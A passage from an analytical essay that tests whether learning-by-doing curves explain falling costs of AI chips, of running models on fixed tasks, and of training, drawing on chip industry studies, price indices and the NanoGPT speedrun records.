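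Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied this learning in DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. As many as 90% of new chips could be faulty at first, but with experience that share could fall below 10%. Their data covered quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, across seven generations, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. Because each generation is a fairly uniform product, they could fit a separate learning curve to each and avoid attributing gains from a new design to experience.

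They had prices but no production costs. The first firm to sell a new generation has a monopoly and can charge far more than cost, but it may later face 20 competitors. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated each firm's profit margin from its market share and from how strongly buyers respond to price. In their model, a monopolist would charge 2.25 times its cost, while a firm with a tenth of the market would charge only 1.06 times. Competition alone could thus cut the price by more than half. (Cost here means the cost of one more chip, less the future savings from the experience it provides.)

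After this correction, the learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across products. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of what a firm learned came from others. Knowledge passed between countries as easily as within them.

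Very little of the learning passed from one generation to the next. Experience with the previous generation made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. Seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation, while five established firms left. A curve like ARK's, which joins five generations into one line, assumes that experience carries over between them, but Irwin and Klenow found little evidence that it does.

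Even this study could not fully separate experience from time. Adding a time trend to the equation barely changed the average learning rate, which was 18%, but it lowered the rate for the 1-megabit generation from 18% to 1% and raised the rate for the 4-megabit generation from 19% to 32%. Irwin and Klenow also had no figures for research spending after production began. This matters because *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume itself. Like the managers in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, chip makers have to act on what they learn from production.

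The closest evidence on logic chips, which do the calculating, comes from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). They used 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought chips from foundries between 2004 and 2019. Their model accounts for wages, chip complexity, competition, and changes over time that affect all foundries. It also gives each manufacturing technology its own cost level, so a move to a better technology does not count as learning.

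The estimated learning rate depends on whose experience is counted. It is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from its own output of one technology, 12% if its experience with other technologies is added, and 22% if foreign foundries' experience is added too. The last increase relies on latecomers, such as Chinese foundries, having entered at lower prices than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan had charged. Goldberg and colleagues interpret this as learning from the pioneers, but they acknowledge that it may include general progress, such as better machines from shared suppliers. The carryover between technologies is larger than Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, though a chip made with another technology provided less than a fifth as much experience as one made with the same technology.

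### Production cost and price

Even rapid learning in the factory would have little effect on what AI companies pay for chips. In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI estimated the manufacturing cost of the B200, a Blackwell chip one generation newer than the H100. The logic die, which does the calculating, accounts for less than 15% of that cost. Memory accounts for $2,900, and the packaging that joins the parts for $1,100. Nvidia's gross margin is about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. If better yields halved the cost of the logic die and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by less than 2%. Halving the entire production cost would save buyers 10%.

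The H100 shows roughly how price changed with cumulative sales for a nearly unchanged product. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 18% after inflation. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, cumulative sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 grew from about 250,000 to 4.2 million, or four doublings, so the price fell by only about 5% per doubling. Manufacturing costs may have fallen faster, with little of the savings passed on to buyers.

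Most of the gain for buyers came from new generations. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is faster than the longer-run figure in Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, but well below ARK's figures:

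| Source | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Equivalent yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| ARK Invest, 2014–2022 | 93% | 48% |
| ARK Invest, forecast for 2022–2030 | 142% | 59% |
| Rahman, published in 2024 | 30% | 23% |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 49% | 33% |

The forecast row follows from ARK's end points, $59 in 2022 and 5 cents in 2030. Cost would have to fall by 59% a year, faster than in ARK's own historical data. At ARK's learning rate, that requires cumulative volume to grow about 3.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, not far below that rate. With growth like that, ARK's curve predicts that cost would fall by about 55% a year, but it fell by 33%. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, cost will fall from ARK's $59 to about $2.40 in 2030, nearly fifty times the forecast. The comparison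 is approximate because Epoch's figures use purchase prices and leave out electricity.

A new curve fitted to Epoch AI's figures would look more reasonable. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year and volume grows 3.3-fold, the learning rate is 21%, almost exactly Wright's figure for airframes. But performance is again counted in both cost and volume, and the result changes with the period. *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, puts growth in computing power sold at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would raise the learning rate to 26%. Epoch AI also partly inferred the sales figures from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices, so an error in a price would affect both cost and volume.

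Over these three years, the release of a new chip generation explains price changes better than cumulative volume does. In 2023 the computing power sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year, yet performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024. Volume growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar began to double yearly as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. If higher volume quickly lowered costs, performance per dollar should have improved faster in the earlier period. Experience could still have a delayed effect by improving later designs, and high demand may have kept prices up in 2023 while costs fell.

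High demand still affects prices. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's overview of November 2026, reports that demand continues to exceed supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while logic dies did not. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Part of that rise reflects larger memories, since a B200 has 192 gigabytes and an H100 has 80. In a shortage, prices can rise along with volume even while factories are learning, because buyers compete for parts that suppliers cannot quickly make more of.

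Peak speed also doesn't fully measure how useful a chip is for AI. Epoch AI has begun to measure capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as speed. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, a given amount of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful, so the 49% may understate recent progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware can still explain only part of that fall.

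## Inference: the falling price of a fixed level of performance

The same money buys about 50% more computing power in AI chips each year. The price of a given result from a model has fallen much faster. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye (2026) use this example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* to illustrate a fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test.

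The two models in the example are different products, so the fall in price does not mean that OpenAI got better at running o3. For inference to follow an experience curve, the price has to fall as the number of tokens served rises, but the published studies measure only how the price changes over time.

### How fast the price falls

Of the recent broad estimates, Epoch AI's shows the fastest decline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

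Gundlach and colleagues arrived at 5- to 10-fold a year for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by archived prices per token. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per question. They then fitted the cost of running the test to the score and the date:

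log cost = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time) + noise

The score enters the regression on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The estimates use only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, since a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those. That cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but that estimate uses only 13 prices and its 90% interval includes the possibility of no fall.

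To find the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Prices fell faster among all models. If shrinking profit margins explain the difference, they account for a further factor of 1.2 a year on the science test and 2.5 on the mathematics test. Dividing the open-weight rate by the improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress.

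The hardware adjustment contains a small error. It divides by 1.43, as if hardware costs fell 30% a year, but Rahman's 30% is a gain in performance per dollar, so the divisor should be 1.3. That leaves a fall of about 3.6-fold. Using Epoch AI's more recent 49% gain leaves 3.1-fold, so "about 3-fold" still holds. Because this figure is what remains after removing two other causes, it includes the effects of better training data, better model designs and better software for running the models, along with any learning by doing in inference.

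*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower declines. Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted models into three tiers, mainly by price per million input tokens. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (under $0.50), every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the flagship tier (above $5). These rates are equivalent to yearly falls of 47%, 36% and 18%. In the flagship tier, the fitted trend explained only 3% of the variation in prices.

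The tiers cause much of the difference from the other studies. When a new model matches last year's flagship at a tenth of the price, it enters a cheaper tier and leaves the flagship price unchanged. Tracking prices within a tier therefore misses this fall in the price of a given level of performance. Du's longest comparison crosses the tiers, from OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 3.9-fold fall each year, without adjusting for the later model's better performance.

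Estimates that average over the whole market also show a slower fall than those that follow its cheapest models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gathered 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu counted every model on sale equally, including those that few people bought. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, gave more weight to heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 71% a year.

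| Study | Price measured | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test at a given score, best-value models | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at a given quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, all models | 1.7-fold |
| Du | List price per token within a price tier | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

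In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with the fastest falls in the most recent year. That study measured the price per token and ignored how many tokens each answer took, which Gundlach and colleagues give as one reason their figure is lower. More recently, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from CatalystNeuro, calculated from measured costs per task that a given level of capability had become about 30 times cheaper in a year. Zhu could not establish any fall in the cost per completed task, but had usable token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

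### From years to tokens

None of these studies fits price to the cumulative number of tokens served, and the earlier ones that Zhu reviews also report yearly rates. A rough experience curve therefore has to combine price data from one place with volume data from another. If both change at steady rates, Sahal's algebra gives the learning exponent directly:

b = ln(yearly fall in price) / ln(yearly growth in cumulative tokens)

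Both quantities are factors, such as 13 for a 13-fold fall. If cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year, a 13-fold fall in price gives b = ln 13 / ln 10 = 1.11 and a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−1.11), or 54%. A 5-fold fall gives b = 0.70 and a learning rate of 38%. Both rates are far above the 20% or so typical of manufacturing.

Tenfold growth is only an assumption, and the data on volume vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026. That is about 35-fold growth a year, and if growth was roughly steady, the cumulative total grew at about the same rate. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models. Still, its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

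The capacity to run models has grown much more slowly, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Token counts can grow faster than capacity if people use smaller models or keep their chips busier. The kind of tokens being processed has also changed. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, typically sends back the whole history of the task at each step, and the server can reuse stored results instead of processing the old text again. In the agent workload behind *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), this reuse rate exceeded 95%. Processing a million tokens in 2026 can therefore take a small fraction of the work it would have taken in 2024.

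The table gives the learning rate for each combination of price and volume. Its last row uses the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token, which fell by only 17% a year.

| Price measure and yearly fall | Tokens grow 4.6-fold a year | Tokens grow 10-fold | Tokens grow 35-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, Roodman (13-fold) | 69% | 54% | 39% |
| Fixed score, Gundlach and colleagues, low end (5-fold) | 52% | 38% | 27% |
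| Quality-adjusted, Zhang and colleagues (3.4-fold) | 43% | 31% | 21% |
| Average price paid, Zhang and colleagues (1.2-fold) | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The results range from 4% to 69% for one industry over roughly the same years. The quality-adjusted price and the 35-fold growth are the best-matched pair because they come from the same marketplace. They give 21%, close to the rate Wright found for airframes. But the chip data also gave 21% for one period and one choice of unit, and with results this spread out, at least one was likely to be near 20%.

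The average price falls so slowly because buyers keep moving to better models. A developer who switches to a better model at the same price per token gets more for the money but leaves the average unchanged. The average can also fall without technical progress, if buyers switch to simpler models. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that the average price its American customers paid dropped from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. That is an annual rate of decline of about 65%, nearly four times the rate on OpenRouter, though Ramp's figures start from a peak. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Ramp's chief economist attributed the drop to a mix of price cuts and customers switching to simpler models.

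Cost rises with experience if the unit is the best answer available rather than a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and wrote out longer reasoning. If the number of tokens grows tenfold a year, even the low end of that range means that cost rises by 39% with each doubling of tokens.

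A fixed score is the closest equivalent to an unchanged product, so the upper rows of the table are better suited to an experience curve. But these rows have a mismatch too, because their price is for one level of performance while their volume includes tokens from every model. The proper volume would be the number of tokens served at that level or above, which nobody publishes.

If growth in cumulative tokens slowed from tenfold to threefold a year, the price would fall 3.4-fold a year under an experience curve with an exponent of 1.11, but still 13-fold a year under a time trend.

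### Does serving more tokens cause the fall?

Of the four tests for a claim of learning by doing, inference comes closest to passing the one that requires volume to be measured independently. OpenRouter counts tokens as they pass through it, so its volume figures do not depend on an estimate of price, unlike the sales figures for chips, which partly did.

Test scores may not be a constant unit of performance, because some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. Zhu checked nine tests that link older and newer models and found signs consistent with this in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated distances between them and lowered the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%. Under two other ways of handling measurement error, the logarithmic rate of decline fell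 by more than half. A cheap model that has effectively memorized part of a test will seem to offer last year's capability for less money, so the fixed-score studies may also overstate the fall in price.

Nearly all of the quality-adjusted fall in price came from the arrival of new models. Zhu found that the posted price of an unchanged model fell by only about 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues found a fall of 14% a year when they counted every model version equally, but a rise of about 11% when they weighted versions by use, because two popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. In Zhu's data, two months in 2025 account for half of the quality-adjusted fall, and the main new models in those months were small or cheap ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, likewise found that new models lowered the cost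 of a correct answer more than techniques such as asking an existing model several times and taking the majority answer.

Rapid replacement limits how much experience anyone can gain with a single model. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and its developer typically withdraws it after sixteen months. But the market grew so fast that the median leading version still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as it had at the start, despite its much smaller share. With steady sales, cumulative volume grows twelvefold between the end of the first month and the end of the first year, or about 3.6 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the price would fall by 55% over those eleven months. The actual fall is much smaller, so if experience with a model does cut the cost of running it, sellers keep the savings.

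List prices are a poor guide to cost. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after its launch, according to Roytburg, and competition probably explains much of a cut that large within months. Du compares the early 2025 prices of two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and OpenAI's o1 at $15. Du takes the gap as a sign of market power, arguing that nobody could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But a seller can also price below cost, and investors have been willing to fund losses at AI companies. A price war would then produce a steep fall in prices that has little to do with efficiency.

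People also use more tokens when the price falls. Suppose that research alone cuts the price fivefold a year, that demand would have tripled anyway, and that customers respond to the lower price by buying five times as many tokens. Usage then grows 15-fold a year, and the fitted learning rate is 34%, even though nobody has learned anything from serving tokens. Nordhaus's warning about reverse causation is especially relevant to inference because token prices have fallen much faster than the prices in the examples that prompted it.

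The remaining requirement is that volume should not simply rise with time, and so far token use has had no slump like the one in Boeing's orders after 1944. The first half of 2026 is a weak substitute. In the spring, many companies urged employees to use as many tokens as they could, a fashion known as "tokenmaxxing". If volume drives prices down, prices should have fallen quickly. Instead, Ramp's average price peaked in March, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an expensive new model, and it fell after companies began to steer employees toward cheaper ones. Zhu's quality-adjusted index did not fall between January and July. Its uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow a moderate decline, and experience might take months to affect prices, so the episode is only weak evidence against a volume law.

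### Why old scores get cheaper more slowly

Roodman's finding that the price decline slows with age appears to support an experience curve. If sales at a given performance level were constant, the second quarter would double cumulative sales, but the ninth would add only an eighth. On an experience curve, the quarterly fall in price, measured in logarithms, would therefore shrink to about a sixth of its early value. The observed fall slowed from 66% to 32% a quarter, which on the same logarithmic measure is a smaller reduction, to about 36% of the early value. Growing sales could explain the difference.

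This explanation works only if experience is counted separately for each performance level. The total number of tokens served across the industry grows at a single rate at any given date, so if that total drove prices, old and new performance levels would become cheaper at the same speed. But Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the price fell 31-fold a year among models in their highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest range.

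Roodman and Bye suggest instead that when a model first reaches a new level, its developer has few or no rivals and can charge a premium, which competition then removes. The premium would have to be very large to explain the whole slowdown. If the quarterly rate of price decline slowed evenly over the two years, the price would fall about 350-fold. At the final rate throughout, it would fall 22-fold, so a fading premium would have to account for the remaining factor of 16. In Irwin and Klenow's model of memory chips, a monopolist charged only 2.25 times its cost. The price gap between o1 and R1 was 27-fold, but R1 was also more efficient by design, since it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) for each token.

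Open-weight models give some evidence about the role of margins, because competing hosts can sell the same model, which should keep their margins low. Prices for these models also fell faster at high scores than at low ones. Gundlach and colleagues found one sudden price drop among models with mid-range scores that did not appear among open-weight models, and they suspect that competition caused it. Margins therefore seem to explain part of the slowdown, but technical progress must be slowing as well.

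A likely explanation is that smaller models replace large ones. The first model to reach a score is usually built to be as capable as possible, with little regard for cost. Developers can then train smaller models to do the same work. The venture capital firm a16z gave this as a major reason for falling prices in 2024, along with better fine-tuning and competition from open models. It said developers were training small models on far more text than researchers had previously thought worthwhile. These savings shrink as models approach the smallest size that can still reach the score. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from cheaper hardware, which fits the 1.7-fold yearly fall in price at the lowest scores, not far above the 1.5-fold gain in chip performance per dollar. Research into smaller models would produce the same slowdown even if developers served no customers.

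### The same model on the same chip

Factory learning in the strict sense means making the same product with the same equipment at lower cost. The equivalent for inference is getting more tokens per second from the same model on the same chip. If the chip costs the same to rent and run, the cost per token falls in proportion.

Such gains can be large. MLPerf is an industry benchmark to which companies submit timed results. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports, using Nvidia's figures, that systems of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips ran DeepSeek-R1 2.77 times as fast per chip as the same hardware had six months earlier. At constant hardware cost, that cuts the cost per token by 64%. Fixed-performance prices fall 13-fold a year, or 3.6-fold in six months, so better software alone came close to the overall trend for this model and chip. The pace is unlikely to last, because the system was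 new at the first test and software for a new system usually has the most room for improvement. Companies also tune their software for the benchmark.

The changes behind the gain were the work of engineers, who reorganized how the chips do the computation:

- Kernel fusion combines several small steps into one, so that the chip spends less time moving intermediate results in and out of memory.
- Disaggregated serving uses separate groups of chips to read the user's text and to write the answer, because the two jobs strain different parts of the hardware.
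- Wide expert parallelism spreads a model's specialized sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few, over many chips.
- Multi-token prediction lets the model guess several tokens ahead and then check them together.

Nvidia's engineers find and remove bottlenecks one at a time, much as managers in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied found and removed causes of defects. The plant had to build cars to discover its problems, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, can find bottlenecks by running test traffic without selling any tokens. Real traffic may still help by showing which problems are worth solving. Quilici and colleagues write that long tasks by AI agents have come to dominate commercial inference since late 2025. Software tuned for short questions and answers then has to handle sessions of up to a million tokens, which creates new bottlenecks for engineers to find.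 Finding them is closer to Arrow's idea of learning from new problems than to learning by repetition.

A company that serves many tokens has a cost advantage, but much of it comes from scale. Du notes that the cost of a token falls as a provider processes more requests together and keeps its chips busier. A chip has to read the model's numbers from memory to write each token, and one reading can serve many users at once. This saving depends on how many requests arrive at the same moment, not on how many the provider has handled in the past, so a new company with heavy traffic would get it immediately.

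Whether cumulative volume gives a provider a further advantage depends on how quickly knowledge spreads, and knowledge about the software that runs models spreads fast. Two of the main programs, SGLang and vLLM, are open source, so any provider can download the latest version. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a free benchmark, InferenceX, that repeatedly tests this software on chips from different makers. In one type of test, with work spread over many chips, SemiAnalysis found that SGLang performed as well on AMD's chips as on Nvidia's. AMD had also given up its own separate version of vLLM to contribute to the shared one. Test workloads are becoming public too. The benchmark that Quilici and colleagues describe includes an openly released data set that they value at $3 million.

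When improvements spread this freely, a provider's own past volume should matter little for its costs, though the experience of the whole industry could still matter. Irwin and Klenow found that memory chip makers learned more from their own experience than from their rivals'. That difference should be smaller with open software, at least for models that anyone can run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may learn more privately, since only they and their partners run their most capable models. In September 2026, Ramp's customers paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens to OpenAI and 90 cents to Anthropic, but these prices can't show how much each company's own experience lowers its costs, because the two companies sell different models and can choose different margins. Measuring that would require each company's monthly cost of running one unchanged model, along with the number of tokens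 the company had served by then.

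## Training: the falling cost of repeating an old result

The cost of training the largest AI models rises every year, while the cost of matching an older model falls. According to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, the cost of training the most capable models of their time grows 3.5-fold a year. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

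Repeating an old training result has become cheaper even as frontier runs have become more expensive. The computation used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, so developers have to spend roughly 3.4 times as much to get five times the computation. They could have kept training GPT-2 for less and less money, but they chose to build larger models.

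Rising spending on new models is therefore no evidence against learning. An aircraft maker that switched from small airplanes to airliners would also spend more per airplane, however much its workers had learned. In training, the closest thing to a fixed product is an old result that someone repeats.

### Image classification

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied this idea to image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, as VentureBeat reported, and by 2019 it had fallen by a factor of 44. This figure excludes savings from cheaper chips, because Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, hardware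 would have contributed a further factor of about 11.

They found similar gains in translation and game playing. Google's Transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed an earlier Google translation system with 61 times less computation three years later. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, matched an improved version of its predecessor with 8 times less computation one year later. Practice at training the older systems is unlikely to explain gains like these, since the Transformer was a new design.

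ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) measured training cost in dollars instead of operations. Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, cost about $1,000 on rented computers in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. ARK attributed a factor of 16 to hardware and a factor of 8 to software and training methods. Multiplied together, these give 128, close to the hundredfold fall. ARK forecast that the cost would reach $1 by the end of 2020.

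ARK's data came from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train networks quickly and cheaply, and costs in a new competition tend to fall fastest at the start. Howard's April 2018 report on one entry, listed in Gwern's *‘experience curve’ directory*, has a cost of $25 in its title. On these figures, the cost fell 40-fold by that spring and only 2.5-fold afterwards. The tenfold yearly rate that ARK projected into 2020 is an average of the fast early fall and the much slower one that followed.

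ARK has presented falling training costs as a case of Wright's law, but its 2020 analysis gives only a yearly rate of decline. It includes no count of the networks trained, so the cost can't be plotted against volume. ARK's later curve for Nvidia's accelerators does include volume, but it could explain at most the hardware part of the decline.

### Seven years of GPT-2

The best-documented case is the largest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has reproduced it several times. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he estimates that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours to train the original. At the 2019 price of $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000. Later runs used a single computer with eight H100 chips.

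| Date | Training run | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's first reproduction | 24 | $672 |
| October 2024 | Improved methods from a public competition | about 10 | $233 |
| 2025 | Karpathy's nanochat at its launch | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat after further work | 3.04 | $73 |

The 2025 figure multiplies the 12 hours by the price of $24 an hour in Willison's *nanochat*. In March 2026, switching to different training data cut the time again, to 2.02 hours, which costs about $48.

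The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73, and the causes changed over that time. For the period up to 2024, Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and about 3 to using fewer operations, mainly through better data and better use of it. That leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for running the chips more efficiently, depending on the estimate of the original cost. Gundlach warns that the prices and the guesses about OpenAI's training could be off by a factor of four, so running the chips more efficiently may have contributed almost nothing. From 2024 to January 2026, the cost fell another ninefold on the same type of chip. The hourly price dropped only from $28 to $24, so nearly all of the saving came from cutting the training time from 24 hours to 3.

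The product was not quite the same each time, though. The 2024 reproductions had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, while the 2026 run had to beat it on an average of 22 tests. Gundlach also points out that the newer training data may resemble HellaSwag more closely. The $73 covers only one successful run, not Karpathy's time or the experiments that led to it.

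### The speedrun as an experience curve

Many of nanochat's methods came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight H100s until its loss falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Since the chips, the text and the target are fixed, the speedrun is about as close to a constant unit as AI research gets.

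The log lists the date, the time and the change behind each record. The first entry, from May 2024, is Karpathy's code, which took 45 minutes. The third record, at 24.9 minutes, introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training). The seventh came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code runs on, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and the time was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. In June an automated research system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), by the system's developer, Recursive.

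If each record counts as one unit of experience, an experience curve accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of training time across the first 41 records, up to October 2025. A steady decline over time accounts for only 69%. The learning exponent is 0.91, which means training time falls by 47% with each doubling of the number of records.

It looks less convincing when the log is divided into three stretches:

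| Records | Period | Minutes | Fall per doubling of records | Fall per month | Average fall per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3.14 | 47% | 30% | 13.7% |
| 19 to 41 | January to October 2025 | 3.14 to 2.35 | 23% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 41 to 77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 42% | about 10% | 1.4% |

Neither rule holds throughout. The fall per doubling halves and then nearly recovers, and the fall per month varies tenfold. The gain per record has stayed almost constant since the 19th record, a pattern METR (2026) also noticed in a second analysis. If the records followed an experience curve, that gain would have shrunk to about a quarter of its size between the 19th record and the 77th.

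The curve's good fit also depends a lot on using the number of records as the unit of volume. Nobody set a record between late January and late May 2025, and larry-dial (2025), in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, describes the time as sitting near three minutes until July. A time trend wrongly predicts improvement during such a lull, while the record count stays flat because only runs that lower the time are counted. This means volume is not independent of cost, so the curve fails the second of the four tests for learning by doing.

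Comparing forecasts is fairer than comparing fit. Someone at the 41st record who knew that 36 more would follow could have used the experience curve to predict 1.33 minutes. The time trend would have given 1.2 to 1.35 minutes, depending on the day in March. The actual time was 1.43 minutes, so both forecasts were somewhat too low, and they were close to each other despite the large difference in fit.

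The log also leaves out failed attempts, because contestants submit only what worked. A four-month pause could mean that people had stopped trying, or that they tried hundreds of things without success. The search theory of Muth and of McNerney and colleagues is about attempts, so testing it would require a record of the failures as well.

### What is the cumulative volume?

The obvious way to measure experience with GPT-2 is to count the GPT-2s that anyone has trained. At a learning rate of 20%, a 600-fold fall in cost takes nearly 29 doublings of that count, which would mean training more than 400 million GPT-2s, starting from OpenAI's one. Nobody has a reason to do that, since a trained model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

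A technology can improve this much with little or no production. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved substantially before anybody sold them, so experience in commercial production could not have been the cause. They traced the gains to deliberate research, in which scientists created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. They did not rule out learning from production, and they noted that the same kinds of research continue after a product reaches the market. But their cases show that a steep decline in cost is not enough to prove that cumulative output caused it.

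The speedrun fits this account well. METR, with help from an AI model, sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Measured in logarithms, the ideas taken directly account for more than half of the total gain. The twelfth record, for instance, cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool that came from work outside the speedrun.

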